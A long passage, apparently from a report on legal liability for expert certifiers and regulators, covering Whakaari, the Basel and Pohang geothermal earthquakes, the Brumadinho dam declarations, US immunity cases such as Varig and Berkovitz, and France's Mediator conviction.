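GNS Science pleaded guilty in May 2023. The maximum fine was NZ$500,000, and WorkSafe argued for a starting point between $150,000 and $250,000 (RNZ, *GNS Science pushes for lower fine over Whakaari failings*, 2024). Judge Thomas started at $90,000, partly because the pilots knew the island and worked for tour companies that had their own duty to assess the risk. He took off 20 per cent for the guilty plea and another 20 per cent for the institute's safety record, cooperation and public service, which left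 $54,000. GNS pointed out that the money would have to come from its operating budget, but the judge replied that the public interest in holding public bodies to account outweighed this.

In its *Whakaari update*, GNS Science acknowledged that it should have exchanged information with helicopter operators in a more structured way. It also said it had undertaken an independent health and safety review and was implementing the recommendations. These changes concern how GNS protects the people who work for it, and the case offers volcanologists very little guidance on how to word bulletins for tourists.

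### Häring and the Basel earthquake

Markus Häring's company set out to build a geothermal power station under Basel, a Swiss city that an earthquake destroyed in 1356. The company drilled a well about five kilometres deep and, in December 2006, pumped in water at high pressure to open cracks in the hot rock. It planned to circulate water through those cracks later to bring the heat to the surface.

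Small tremors are a normal result of this technique, and the company had a plan to slow or stop the pumping if they became too strong. On 8 December the company stopped pumping after one such tremor, but a few hours later a magnitude 3.4 earthquake shook the city. Residents reported cracked walls and plaster, and insurance claims totalled millions of francs.

Prosecutors charged Häring personally with deliberately damaging property. Under Swiss law, a person acts intentionally if he thinks a result possible and accepts it, so prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted to crack anyone's walls. A developer who writes down that his work may damage buildings therefore gives prosecutors evidence that he knew of the risk, even though he has behaved more responsibly than one who never considers it. A certifier who records a small remaining risk and signs anyway could face a similar argument.

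The court acquitted Häring in December 2009, finding that he had neither damaged property deliberately nor acted carelessly. The Basel authorities, who had supported the project, ended it the same month after a study predicted further damage if it continued. They could stop the drilling as too risky without showing that anyone had done wrong.

### The Pohang earthquake

A magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck Pohang, an industrial city on South Korea's east coast, on 15 November 2017. In 2019, a government-appointed research team concluded that a nearby geothermal project had triggered it. The project was state-funded research and used the same technique as Häring's.

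A magnitude 3.1 earthquake on 15 April 2017, seven months before the destructive one, was a warning, but the project went ahead.

In August 2024 prosecutors indicted five people for professional negligence causing death and injury. Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict 5 People Related to ‘Pohang Earthquake Trigger’* reported that two were the head and a director of the company that led the consortium, and two were researchers at a government-funded institute. The fifth directed research for another participant. Prosecutors did not charge the ministry officials responsible for supervising the project, because they found it difficult to establish that the officials had been negligent.

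The Pohang branch of the Daegu District Court acquitted all five in July 2026, and prosecutors appealed within days. According to the prosecutors, as 이 (2026) reported in *‘포항촉발지진 관계자 5명 무죄' 불복한 검찰*, the judges accepted that the pumping had triggered the earthquake but found that the defendants had not breached their duty of care over safety. Korean law, like Italian law, allows people to be convicted of ordinary negligence in their occupation, so prosecutors did not need to prove gross negligence.

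Residents had meanwhile sued for damages. In November 2023 the same district court awarded 3 million won (about US$2,300) to everyone who had been in Pohang for both the main earthquake and a strong aftershock in February 2018, and 2 million won to those who had been there for only one. The judges attributed the earthquake to the geothermal project and held the state liable, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pohang Earthquake Compensation Ruling Totaling 100 Billion Won*. Eventually 499,881 people joined the lawsuits, 96 per cent of the city's population at the time of the earthquake, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Largest Class Action in History*. At the court's rates, damages would have totalled between 1 and 1.5 trillion won.

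An appeal court overturned the award in May 2025 because the residents had not proved negligence. In July 2026, they were still waiting for a final ruling from the Supreme Court. 서울신문's *포항지진 전원 무죄에 검찰 항소…지역사회 우려도 지속* (2026) reports that people in the city feared at the time that the acquittals would also affect the civil suits.

In the same month as the acquittals, however, a civil court in Seoul held two public bodies partly responsible. An insurers' association had paid about 2.3 billion won for damage to insured state buildings, including Pohang's prison and the local prosecutors' office, and it sued to recover the money. The court ordered Innogeo Technology, a company that had carried out the project, to pay the whole sum. It held the Korea Institute of Geoscience and Mineral Resources, a state research institute, and KETEP, the agency that managed the project for the energy ministry,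 jointly liable for about 600 million won of it. Innogeo has practically ceased trading, so the association may get little from it, according to Etoday's *'포항지진' 관리·감독한 에기평·지질연도 배상책임* (2026). The association and both public bodies have appealed.

KETEP, which had taken no part in the pumping, argued that its job was to monitor and administer research and that it had no specific duty to prevent earthquakes. The court answered that a body managing state research must ensure that the research does not endanger lives or property, even if no written rule requires it. At a meeting before the pumping began, KETEP had heard that the project might cause earthquakes, and a ministry official had ordered a plan for managing them. The judges held that KETEP should have checked that the plan existed and was adequate. They also faulted it for extending the project after the April earthquake without a proper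 analysis of the cause.

KETEP's position was the closest to a certifier's of any defendant in these three countries. The work continued because KETEP agreed to an extension, though it neither drilled the wells nor studied the rock. If KETEP had stopped the project in April 2017, it would have written off years of public spending, and nobody would have known that it had spared the city an earthquake. Critics might well have accused it of panicking over a minor tremor.

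The Pohang judgments are hard to reconcile. Courts found somebody at fault in November 2023 and in the Seoul case, but the appeal judges of May 2025 and the criminal court did not. Some difference is expected because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than an award of damages, and nobody from KETEP was on trial in Pohang. But the May 2025 case was civil, and the judges did not find negligence in the project there either. In the autumn of 2026, it was still unclear what care Korean law had required of scientists at Pohang.

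### Describing a danger and creating one

It is generally easier to prove that someone caused harm if they created the danger. The Pohang prosecutors needed geologists to show that pumping water had triggered a fault, and the court apparently accepted this. In L'Aquila, the judges had to work out why each victim had stayed indoors. If the main charge against GNS had gone to trial and required proof that its bulletins caused deaths, the prosecutors would have faced the same difficulty. They would have had to find out which tourists or guides had read the bulletins and would otherwise have stayed away.

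After causation was proved in Basel and Pohang, the argument moved to whether the defendants had been careless, and the first courts to hear the criminal cases acquitted everyone. A certifier falls somewhere between those defendants and the volcanologists who issued bulletins about Whakaari. He does not create the danger, but like the inspector of Perrett's aircraft, he may be able to keep people away from it, whereas visitors to Whakaari were free to ignore a volcanologist's bulletin.

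The choice of defendant mattered too. WorkSafe charged GNS as an organisation and none of its volcanologists, so the institute risked only a fine and a conviction. Häring and the five South Koreans were tried as individuals. The Koreans waited almost nine years after the earthquake for a verdict, and their case is still under appeal. An expert would surely prefer the New Zealand approach, but when the state fines its own research institute, public money moves from one part of the government to another, and the scientists who wrote the risk assessments may hardly notice.

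### Why the officials escaped

The tour companies at Whakaari had attended meetings and used information from GNS, but The Law Association of New Zealand reports that Thomas still blamed them for failing to assess the risk properly themselves and to consult experts. Reparations for the victims came to $10.2 million. In *WorkSafe New Zealand v Whakaari Management Limited* (Thomas 2024), he also fined the company that controlled the island $1,045,000, almost twenty times GNS's fine. The High Court overturned the company's conviction in 2025.

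Public officials fared better than the scientists, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the advice they had received. New Zealand's emergency agency avoided a trial after arguing that the Act did not apply to it. WorkSafe had audited the tour operations, and a legal note published by MLAANZ (2024), the maritime lawyers' association for Australia and New Zealand, calls that auditing inadequate. But WorkSafe brought the prosecutions and was never a defendant. In Basel, the authorities had supported the drilling but left the pumping to Häring's company, and only Häring stood trial.

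An official at the Korean ministry had asked for a plan to manage earthquakes. That request made it harder to call the ministry careless, and the Seoul court also relied on it to show that KETEP ought to have checked the plan. An official can thus reduce his own legal exposure by telling someone else to look into a danger, which increases that person's exposure. Experts who agree to certify a technology for a government would be accepting such an instruction.

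L'Aquila is the exception. The courts there cleared the scientists and convicted an official, De Bernardinis, but he could not claim to have relied on the scientists' advice, because he had spoken before hearing it.

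## The engineers who declared the Brumadinho dam stable

Unlike the earth scientists who stood trial over L'Aquila, Basel and Pohang, the engineers in Brazil had signed a certificate of safety. In September 2018 TÜV SÜD Brasil, a subsidiary of the Munich certification company TÜV SÜD, declared that a dam at an iron ore mine near the town of Brumadinho was stable. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale. At 12:28 on 25 January 2019 the dam collapsed onto the mine's offices and canteen directly below it, and the mud killed 270 people. Relatives often give the number as 272, because two of the victims were pregnant.

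Two organisations on the claimants' side have published much of the recent information about the case. ECCHR, a human rights organisation, filed a criminal complaint in Germany together with victims' relatives, and the law firm Pogust Goodhead represents people who are suing TÜV SÜD for damages. TÜV SÜD Brasil's arguments appear at length in the files of Brazil's Comptroller General (CGU), a federal anti-corruption authority that investigated the firm.

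### What the declaration was for

The dam held tailings, the wet waste left after a mine extracts its ore. Brazil revised its rules in 2017, after another tailings dam had collapsed at Mariana. Owners of such dams have since had to send the national mining agency regular declarations of whether the dam counts as stable (positive) or not (negative). The owner and an outside auditor sign each declaration jointly, according to CGU's *Relatório Final*. TÜV SÜD Brasil signed two positive declarations in 2018, one on 13 June after a thorough review required every three years, and one on 26 September after a regular inspection.

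The agency depended heavily on these documents. Brazilian authorities usually step in only when a certifier reports a problem, according to ECCHR's *Q&A*. TÜV SÜD Brasil itself said that a negative declaration would have closed the dam and led to additional safety measures. The auditor therefore had some of the control that the inspector of Perrett's aircraft had. A stability declaration's only purpose is to certify, unlike the British geologists' report in Bangladesh, which they could say was never a certificate of safe water.

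### A factor of safety of 1.09

Engineers judge whether a dam will hold by calculating its factor of safety:

factor of safety = resisting strength ÷ driving load

At exactly 1, the dam is only just strong enough to hold. Below 1, it fails.

The strength of wet waste depends on how quickly the load on it changes. If the load changes slowly, water drains out and the grains go on supporting each other. Engineers call this the drained condition. If the load changes quickly, the water cannot escape, and its pressure breaks the forces that hold the grains together. In the worst case the waste liquefies and flows like a thick liquid. CGU considers it fairly certain that the dam at Brumadinho failed this way.

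TÜV SÜD Brasil calculated a safety factor of 1.6 for the drained condition, above the 1.5 that the Brazilian standard required, and CGU does not dispute that result. For the undrained condition, which matters for liquefaction, the company calculated 1.09. This means that the dam's strength was only 9 per cent greater than the load on it, so losing about 8 per cent of that strength would bring it to the point of failure. With a factor of 1.3 it would have to lose 23 per cent, and with 1.5 it would have to lose 33 per cent.

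The Brazilian standard in force in 2018 set no minimum safety factor for liquefaction and left the choice to the auditor. Vale had an internal target of 1.3, which TÜV SÜD Brasil says was not binding. CGU found that rules and good practice in Brazil and abroad set minimums between 1.1 and 1.6, depending on the situation. The dam's 1.09 was just below the lowest of these.

The firm argued in its own defence that if it had wanted to deceive anyone, it could have used earlier auditors' assumptions about the strength of the waste, which would have given a result above 1.3. That is a good reason to think the engineers did the calculation honestly. But it also means that a different set of professional assumptions could change the result by more than 0.2, while the dam's margin above failure was only 0.09.

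### Doubts and contracts

The engineers knew the dam had problems, because they sent Vale 17 safety recommendations, some intended to reduce the risk of triggering liquefaction. They also discussed the factor of safety in messages among themselves and with Vale. In May 2018, shortly before the first declaration, TÜV SÜD emailed a member of Vale's geotechnical staff to ask for material that would support a signature. CGU took this from the findings of an independent committee that Vale had hired.

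Other internal emails suggest that TÜV SÜD Brasil's staff feared losing Vale's existing business if they too refused to certify the dam, according to ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho*. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) dates these messages to May 2018 as well.

ECCHR reports that several auditors had already refused to certify the dam because of safety defects. It also reports that, according to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale regularly took contracts away from certifiers whose results it disliked. CGU's evidence of fraud begins with two such changes. Vale replaced the engineering firm Tractebel with TÜV SÜD Brasil for the June declaration, and it chose TÜV SÜD Brasil over another consultancy, Potamos, for a separate project at the dam.

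In its defence, TÜV SÜD Brasil told CGU that companies often change auditors, that Potamos had asked too high a price, and that Vale had awarded the separate project before either declaration. Its factors of safety were lower than those of earlier auditors, and it accused Tractebel of copying old results. Vale would hardly have hired a stricter auditor to punish a lenient one. That is a fair point about the calculation, but Vale needed a signed declaration more than a high factor of safety, and TÜV SÜD Brasil signed. The date of the separate project's contract does not settle much either, since a client can cancel a contract or decline to renew it.

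According to ECCHR, the criminal investigators found that TÜV SÜD Brasil had lowered its standards to reach the required factor of safety. CGU's account is slightly different and probably more accurate. Its investigators accepted that the firm had calculated more cautiously than its predecessors, but wrote that an unusually low result should have made it more careful. Instead, they wrote, the firm "found a way" to treat the dam as safe, in effect by lowering the minimum factor of safety it would accept.

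### The firm's defence

TÜV SÜD Brasil denies that it committed fraud. CGU's *Nota Técnica nº 2449/2024* (2024) quotes at length the firm's request for CGU to reconsider its decision. The firm argued that it had followed the Brazilian standards of the time and had reasonably concluded, from what it knew then, that the dam was safe enough. It said it had no reason to expect a sudden change of load that would create undrained conditions, because the dam was no longer in use. It added that a panel of experts had found no critical problem, and that the standard left the minimum for liquefaction to the auditor, as CGU's investigators had conceded.

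The firm also argued that a declaration describes the dam only on the day it is issued, and that the dam had deformed progressively afterwards. It said that Vale had failed to carry out the 17 recommendations and that the public authorities were responsible for enforcing them.

CGU's investigators answered that a truly strict auditor would have withheld the declaration until Vale had complied. This seems right, because a certifier who issues a certificate with 17 warnings attached gives up the only means of making the owner act on them. An owner that already has a positive declaration has little reason to do the remaining work, and TÜV SÜD Brasil itself said that Vale had not done it.

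The investigators also criticised the firm for omitting an incident that occurred on 11 June 2018, two days before the first declaration, while workers were installing deep drains in the dam. The firm said the problem was solved within three days and caused no lasting damage. But neither Vale nor the firm reported it to the mining agency, which later said it deserved the highest rating for seriousness.

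### The fine for a false declaration

CGU treated the declarations as an offence under Brazil's anti-corruption law because they had obstructed the mining agency's inspections. It did not address whether the declarations had caused the collapse, and its investigators said the offence would have been the same if the dam had held. This resembles Notaro's proposal after L'Aquila for a lesser penalty that does not depend on a disaster.

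According to AGU (2022), the federal government's legal service, investigators first proposed fines of R$364,210 for TÜV SÜD Brasil and R$22.4 million for TÜV SÜD Industrie Service, a German company in the same group. They suspected one of the German company's employees of involvement, but government lawyers found no substantial evidence against the company, and CGU dropped it from the case. The lawyers still maintained in AGU's *Parecer Conjur 093 2023* (2023) that both declarations should have been negative. In November 2023 the minister in charge of CGU fined TÜV SÜD Brasil only R$18,210.51 and ordered it to publish the decision. The firm's request for reconsideration suspended both penalties. By comparison, Vale was fined R$86 million in 2022, and one of Brazil's highest courts has upheld that fine, according to Mining Magazine.

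CGU also found fraud on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require to convict the engineers. Its investigators acknowledged that much of their evidence was circumstantial, and said they would give more weight to what was plausible than to what was proved.

### The homicide trial

Makoto Namba and André Jum Yassuda, two engineers who had attested to the dam's safety, went to jail on 29 January 2019, four days after it collapsed, along with three Vale employees. The Superior Court of Justice soon ordered their release, according to ((o))eco's *STJ manda soltar engenheiros que atestaram segurança de Brumadinho*. In May, a judge in Brumadinho froze up to R$60 million in assets of TÜV SÜD's Brazilian companies and suspended their work on dam safety, as Por Dentro de Minas reported. ECCHR says the Brazilian defendants have lost their licences to practise as engineers, although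 no court has yet decided whether they committed a crime.

In early 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, as well as both companies. The main charge against the individuals is homicide with conditional intent, meaning they allegedly foresaw that people might die and accepted that risk. This is far more serious than the negligence alleged in L'Aquila and Pohang. Swiss prosecutors alleged a similar form of intent against Markus Häring, but his case concerned damage to buildings.

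The engineers' careful calculation now helps the prosecution, just as a developer's record of a risk does when the developer carries on anyway. If the engineers had copied their predecessors' assumptions and reported a safety factor above 1.3, prosecutors would have found it much harder to show that they foresaw a collapse. The engineers can still answer that they knew the margin was small but believed it was enough, which would make them careless at worst. The emails about Vale's business are damaging because they suggest another reason for signing.

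The case then stalled for years while courts disagreed over whether it belonged in the state or federal system. The Superior Court of Justice held that it belonged in the federal courts because the alleged offences, including the stability declarations, affected the interests of a federal regulator. In STF's *RE 1378054* (2022), a single judge of Brazil's Supreme Court quoted that reasoning but sent the case back to the state courts. The Supreme Court ruled for the federal courts in December 2022, and the proceedings had to start again in 2023. The defence then received extra time, partly because it lacked some documents, which delayed the case by another year. Three TÜV SÜD engineers petitioned the Superior Court of Justice in 2024, and federal prosecutors opposed them in MPF's *PGR-Manifestação-688998/2024* (2024).

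The hearings began on 23 February 2026, according to *Linha do tempo 2026* (2026), a chronicle published by TRF6, the federal court for Minas Gerais. They take place on Mondays and Fridays and are scheduled to run until May 2027. According to Itabira Online, the court planned to hear victims' relatives first, then survivors, firefighters, engineers and other experts, and to question the defendants between March and May 2027. Two separate cases deal with environmental crimes. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Justice allowed the prosecution of Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, to resume, as Agência Brasil reported in *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026).

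By then the engineers were trying again to end the case. Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026) describes two appeals asking the Superior Court of Justice to throw out the criminal proceedings, one for an engineer at Vale and one for three engineers at TÜV SÜD. The court rejected both in June, according to a legal column in Correio da Manhã's *Sete estados pedem Forças Armadas nas eleições* (2026).

The Vale engineer had argued that a forensic report by the federal police revealed facts missing from the indictment that might break the causal link between his conduct and the deaths. On 16 June the panel unanimously ruled against him, following the advice of federal prosecutors, who had said that the court could not accept his argument without examining the evidence in depth (MPF's *Núcleo Criminal Informativo 5/2026* (2026)). Causation therefore remains to be decided at trial, and this may yet help the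 TÜV SÜD engineers. The hearings were still under way in December 2026.

### The two cases in Munich

Five relatives of victims filed a criminal complaint in Munich in October 2019 with ECCHR and the Catholic aid organisation Misereor. It names an employee of TÜV SÜD in Germany, who is also a defendant in Brazil, and accuses the company of a regulatory offence. Witnesses reported he had travelled regularly from Munich to Brazil. TÜV SÜD Brasil told CGU that he advised it only on financial and corporate matters, knew nothing about dams and played no part in the declarations. Munich prosecutors opened an investigation, but by May 2026 they had not decided whether to bring charges. ECCHR warns that a ten-year limitation period is nearing its end. If the period runs from the declarations, it will end in 2028.

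The civil claim has moved further. It began with one family and the municipality of Brumadinho, but more than 1,500 claimants have now joined, including over 100 children who lost a parent. They are seeking about €600 million from TÜV SÜD, and close relatives of the dead want around €680,000 each, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). About 200 people have joined a separate labour claim backed by an alliance of trade unions.

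The Munich court follows German procedure but must apply Brazilian law because the harm occurred in Brazil. It spent most of a three-day hearing in May 2026 listening to a German legal scholar explain Brazilian rules on environmental and civil liability. The judges had appointed a geotechnical expert in December 2025, and at the hearing they announced that they would also hear witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees. On 1 December 2026, the newspaper O Tempo reported that the engineers who certified the dam would testify in Munich (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). The court has not yet decided whether TÜV SÜD is liable.

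The claim will depend largely on what would have happened if the engineers had refused to sign. The claimants say that a refusal would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and public warnings. TÜV SÜD Brasil told CGU that a negative declaration would have closed the dam without requiring anyone to evacuate the land below it. The firm said that only Vale could declare an emergency, and that strengthening work would have come too late if the dam was already about to fail.

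Closing the dam would have changed little by itself, because Vale had already stopped using it. But Vale could have saved the people in the offices and canteen without strengthening the dam, by moving them in the four months between the second declaration and the collapse. It is hard to believe that the mining agency would have let hundreds of people eat lunch beneath a dam it knew was unstable. The claimants have to prove this, however, and TÜV SÜD can cite Vale's record of ignoring recommendations in its defense. At least the court does not have to reconstruct each victim's choices, as the judges in L'Aquila did, because the people at the mine had no say in whether the dam was declared stable.

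### When the client pays

Vale hired and paid the firm that was supposed to check its dam. ECCHR calls this an unavoidable conflict of interest. TÜV SÜD Brasil denied any conflict. It said that separate departments did its auditing and consulting, and that such overlaps are common in mining because few people have the necessary expertise. Separate departments may stop a consultant from interfering with an audit, but both departments lose money if the client leaves.

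An official in L'Aquila who worried about prosecution had a reason to over-warn. Payment by Vale worked against that kind of fear, because an auditor who worried about losing the company's business had a reason to sign. The commercial threat was also more immediate, since a refusal could have lost the firm a client within weeks, while even a weak dam might stand for years.

Payment also makes it harder for a certifier to claim an honest mistake. If an engineer on a public salary had accepted a safety factor of 1.09, a court would probably have treated this as a disputed technical judgment within the discretion that the standard allowed. When the engineer's employer depends on the dam's owner for income, the same judgment looks like a favour. TÜV SÜD Brasil says its fees were normal, and they may have been, but prosecutors can present even normal fees as a motive.

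Paying for a certificate does not free the client from blame. Vale knew more about the dam than anyone and had the recommendations. But the arrangement lets each party blame another. TÜV SÜD Brasil blames Vale for ignoring its advice and says the authorities should have enforced it, while the authorities were relying on TÜV SÜD Brasil to tell them if something was wrong.

If the mining agency had chosen and paid the auditor, Vale could not have replaced one that refused to declare the dam stable. The engineers would still have had to decide whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. A fixed minimum of 1.3 in the Brazilian standard would have settled that question, and they could have told Vale that the rule did not allow them to sign.

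## Regulators sued in the United States and convicted in France

Private engineers signed the declarations at Brumadinho, and prosecutors charged nobody from the mining agency that relied on them. In other industries, a public agency certifies the product itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, and a company needs official authorisation to sell a medicine in France. People harmed by an agency's false clearance often lose in American courts, which dismiss claims about official policy judgments without asking whether the official was careless. A French criminal court, by contrast, convicted the national medicines agency of manslaughter in 2021 for leaving a dangerous drug on sale.

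### Suing the American government

Under the old doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody could sue a government without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the American government consented to many suits over deaths, injuries and property damage. A claimant has to show that a federal employee was negligent at work, in circumstances where local law would make a private person liable. The Act also has exceptions, so the government is not always liable for an FAA inspector's mistake when a private firm would be liable for the same mistake by its own inspector.

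But Congress added exceptions, and the one that matters most to certifiers is the discretionary function exception. It bars any claim based on an official's use of discretion, or failure to use it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". A judge who applies it must dismiss the suit even if the official's judgment was terrible. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that Congress wanted to stop judges from second-guessing social, economic and political decisions in damages suits.

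### The Varig fire

A fire spread from a lavatory on a Varig Airlines jet in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but many of the people on board died of asphyxiation, according to LSU Law's *Discretionary Acts*. The airline and survivors sued the American government, alleging that inspectors had negligently failed to check the lavatory's waste bin when they certified the aircraft, according to a later summary by the Ninth Circuit (1986), a federal appeal court.

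The FAA certified aircraft by spot checks, examining some of the work itself and relying heavily on the manufacturer for the rest. The Supreme Court heard the Varig claim together with one about a fire on another aircraft. According to *Collins v. United States*, a later appeals court ruling, neither aircraft met FAA standards, and inspectors may never have looked at either one.

The government nevertheless won unanimously in 1984. Chief Justice Burger held that the exception protected both the spot-check system and the inspectors who carried it out. The FAA could not inspect everything, so it had made a policy decision about how to get the most safety from a limited budget. The inspectors had authority to decide how far to trust a manufacturer and where to spend their time.

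This is a more convincing defence of the system than of the individual inspector, who may have forgotten the bin. Any agency with a limited budget has to leave some things unchecked, but forgetting a bin is hardly a policy judgment. The court nevertheless treated whatever the inspectors missed as a consequence of the system. An English court might have been more sympathetic to the passengers, since the inspector in Perrett's case owed the passenger a duty of care.

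Lower courts have followed the ruling. The Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit over another FAA certificate in 1986, and in 2012 an appeals court dismissed *Holbrook v. United States*, a suit over an FAA inspector's original certification of an aircraft.

### The polio vaccine

In May 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of Orimune, a polio vaccine made by Lederle Laboratories. Within a month he had severe polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. A federal health agency determined that the vaccine had caused the disease. His family settled with Lederle and separately sued the government for licensing the vaccine and for releasing the batch that contained his dose.

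The government tried to have the case dismissed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* argued that licensing a vaccine was indistinguishable from certifying an aircraft, and that the exception covered negligence in running any safety programme. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because Congress had limited the exception to "discretionary" functions rather than all regulatory ones, and the vaccine officials had much less freedom than the aircraft inspectors. The rules required them to receive the manufacturer's test data, examine the product and determine that it met the safety standards before issuing a licence.

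The court set out a test with two steps:

1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribed what to do, there was no discretion to protect, and the claim can proceed.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves public policy? If so, the exception bars the claim.

An older case about a lighthouse illustrates the second step. The government's decision to run a lighthouse was a matter of policy, but once it had decided to run one, it could be liable for letting the light fail.

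The family's complaint was unclear about what exactly the officials had done wrong, so the court went through the possibilities.

| Claim about the officials | Can it proceed? |
|---|---|
| They licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data | Yes |
| They licensed it without determining whether it met the standards | Yes |
| They licensed it after finding that it did not meet the standards | Yes |
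| They wrongly determined that it met the standards | Only if the determination involved no policy judgment |
| They chose a bad policy for checking batches | No |
| They knowingly released a defective batch when agency policy left them no choice but to block it | Yes |

The judges had to assume at this stage that the family's allegations were true. They never found that anyone had skipped a step, and the government could still have won at trial.

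The wrong determination matters most for an expert certifier, because it covers someone who follows every procedure and still reaches the wrong answer. One disputed standard concerned damage to the nervous system. Testers injected the vaccine into monkeys, and it passed only if its effects were no worse than those of a reference product. The family said that applying this standard was a matter of objective science, while the government said it involved a good deal of policy judgment. The court found the regulations too obscure for it to settle the question on the evidence it had, so it left the question to the trial judge.

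Under this argument, the more purely scientific an official's conclusion is, the weaker the government's claim to immunity, so its lawyers have a reason to describe science as policy. If a federal panel certified that a superintelligence had passed a defined set of tests, an injured person could argue that this was a scientific finding and open to challenge. A finding that the remaining risk was acceptable would look much more like policy.

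Agencies also have a reason to keep their rules vague. If American rules set a binding minimum factor of safety for dams, for example, victims could sue the government when an official approved a dam that fell below it. An agency that writes its own rules can avoid such suits by issuing flexible guidance instead, but Congress can impose strict requirements by statute, as it partly did for vaccines.

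### Suing the official

An injured person might try to sue the inspector personally. Federal employees had some immunity from such claims, but in *Westfall v. Erwin* (January 1988), the Supreme Court limited that immunity to acts that involved discretion. The Court reasoned that the threat of a lawsuit would not distort conduct that required no independent judgment.

Congress overrode that decision before the end of the year with a law usually called the Westfall Act. If the attorney general confirms that an employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States normally replaces the employee as defendant. The employee remains immune even if the discretionary function exception then bars the claim against the government. A passenger injured because of a bad inspection may therefore be unable to recover damages from either the inspector or the government, and would have to seek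 compensation from the manufacturer or the airline.

The Act covers people who work officially for an agency without pay, so an unpaid scientist on a government panel might qualify, but it does not cover outside contractors. It also does not bar claims that an official violated the Constitution. Officials have a weaker immunity against those claims, and according to LSU Law they lose it if a reasonable person in the same position would have known that the action was illegal. The Act applies only to civil suits, so it is no defence to a criminal prosecution.

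### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

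Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, alleging that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the software. They prosecuted only one individual, the Boeing pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. They charged nobody at the FAA. Boeing never stood trial, and in November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, over the objections of relatives of the dead.

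The Varig ruling protects decisions about how much checking to leave to a manufacturer, even bad ones. Anyone suing the government over the certification would therefore need to show that FAA staff broke a binding rule, for example by signing without an analysis that the regulations required them to obtain.

### Mediator

Servier, a French drug company, sold Mediator from 1976 to 2009. It presented the drug mainly as a treatment for diabetes and high blood fats, although it mainly suppressed appetite, and some doctors prescribed it for weight loss. Two of Servier's other appetite suppressants, Pondéral and Isoméride, were closely related chemically to Mediator. Servier withdrew both worldwide in 1997 because they caused heart valve disease and dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, according to the timeline in *France's Mediator° trial reveals a cosy relationship* (2021).

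Mediator stayed on the French market for another twelve years. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist, was the first to expose the scale of the damage. In 2010, researchers suspected that the drug had caused up to 2,000 deaths, The National reported.

A Paris court convicted both Servier and the medicines agency in March 2021. It found the agency guilty of causing deaths and injuries through negligence. According to Prescrire's *France's Mediator° trial* (2021), the judges held that by September 1998 the agency had the information it needed to withdraw Mediator. French law exempts the state from prosecution, but the agency could be prosecuted because it was a separate public body. The court fined it €303,000, which Le Quotidien du Médecin breaks down into the €225,000 maximum for the main offence and €78,000 for minor ones.

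The court set a strict date. It expected the agency to act before doctors had reported any case in which the patient had taken Mediator and no other suspect drug. The first such reports came in 1999. The court presumably thought the withdrawal of two related drugs was enough warning.

There is good evidence that a regulator could have drawn that conclusion. *Mediator°* (2021), an account of the trial in the medical journal Prescrire, reports that the Swiss authorities began questioning Servier about the similarity in 1996, and that the company gave up seeking Swiss approval in 1998. A study had shown by 1971 that the human body converts part of Mediator into norfenfluramine, which the two withdrawn drugs also produce. Prescrire had argued against Mediator since 1997 and two of its editors testified at the trial, so it is hardly neutral, but the comparison with Switzerland does not depend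 on its opinion.

The agency's successor, ANSM, took its place in court and did not ask for an acquittal. ANSM announced in *Procès du Mediator* (2021) that it would not appeal, and it paid the fine immediately, according to its *Procès en appel du Médiator* (2023). No higher court has therefore reviewed the finding about September 1998, which makes the case a weaker precedent than the L'Aquila judgments.

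### Why the agency waited

The agency's staff were overworked in the late 1990s. Their inquiry into Mediator, which began in 1995, was one of about 200 under way. The regional centre in charge did not investigate thoroughly. It relied on information from Servier, and one of the centre's representatives told the court that they had believed the company.

Outside experts strongly influenced the agency. Some had taught its staff, who did not always dare to contradict them. The experts preferred consensus to voting, and the agency sought agreement with the companies it regulated. Withdrawing a drug came to require near-certain proof of harm, although Mediator's benefits were poorly established.

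A witness who had helped write a 2011 government report on the affair testified that the agency had searched for an "absolute reason" to withdraw a drug, to avoid any risk of a legal challenge from the manufacturer. Several former heads of the agency denied that fear of litigation had held it back. If the witness was right, the agency's defensive decisions kept a dangerous product on sale. A company can challenge a withdrawal at once, while patients may not fall ill for years and may never connect the illness with the drug.

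The division of work also made it easy to avoid responsibility. One defendant said an expert had no power to decide. A former head of the national committee on side effects called his role honorary and compared himself to an ornament. The agency's director general made the final decisions, but usually followed the licensing committee's opinion. The presiding judge compared the process to a game of pinball. Separating advice from decisions, as the OECD recommends, may protect advisers from improper pressure, but at the French agency it also let advisers and officials shift responsibility to one another.

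### Experts with ties to Servier

Many of the agency's experts also worked for drug companies, which was legal if they declared the connection, kept the agency's discussions secret and stayed out of debates about those companies' products. The agency's former ethics officer testified that only about 40 of its 3,000 experts had filed a declaration in 1997, although members of the licensing committee did declare their interests, averaging seven each. At meetings, some experts with a conflict merely pushed their chairs back from the table.

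The companies could also offer much more money than the agency, which paid its outside experts little or nothing. One defendant, still advising Servier at 85, earned €60,000 a year for about a day and a half of work a week.

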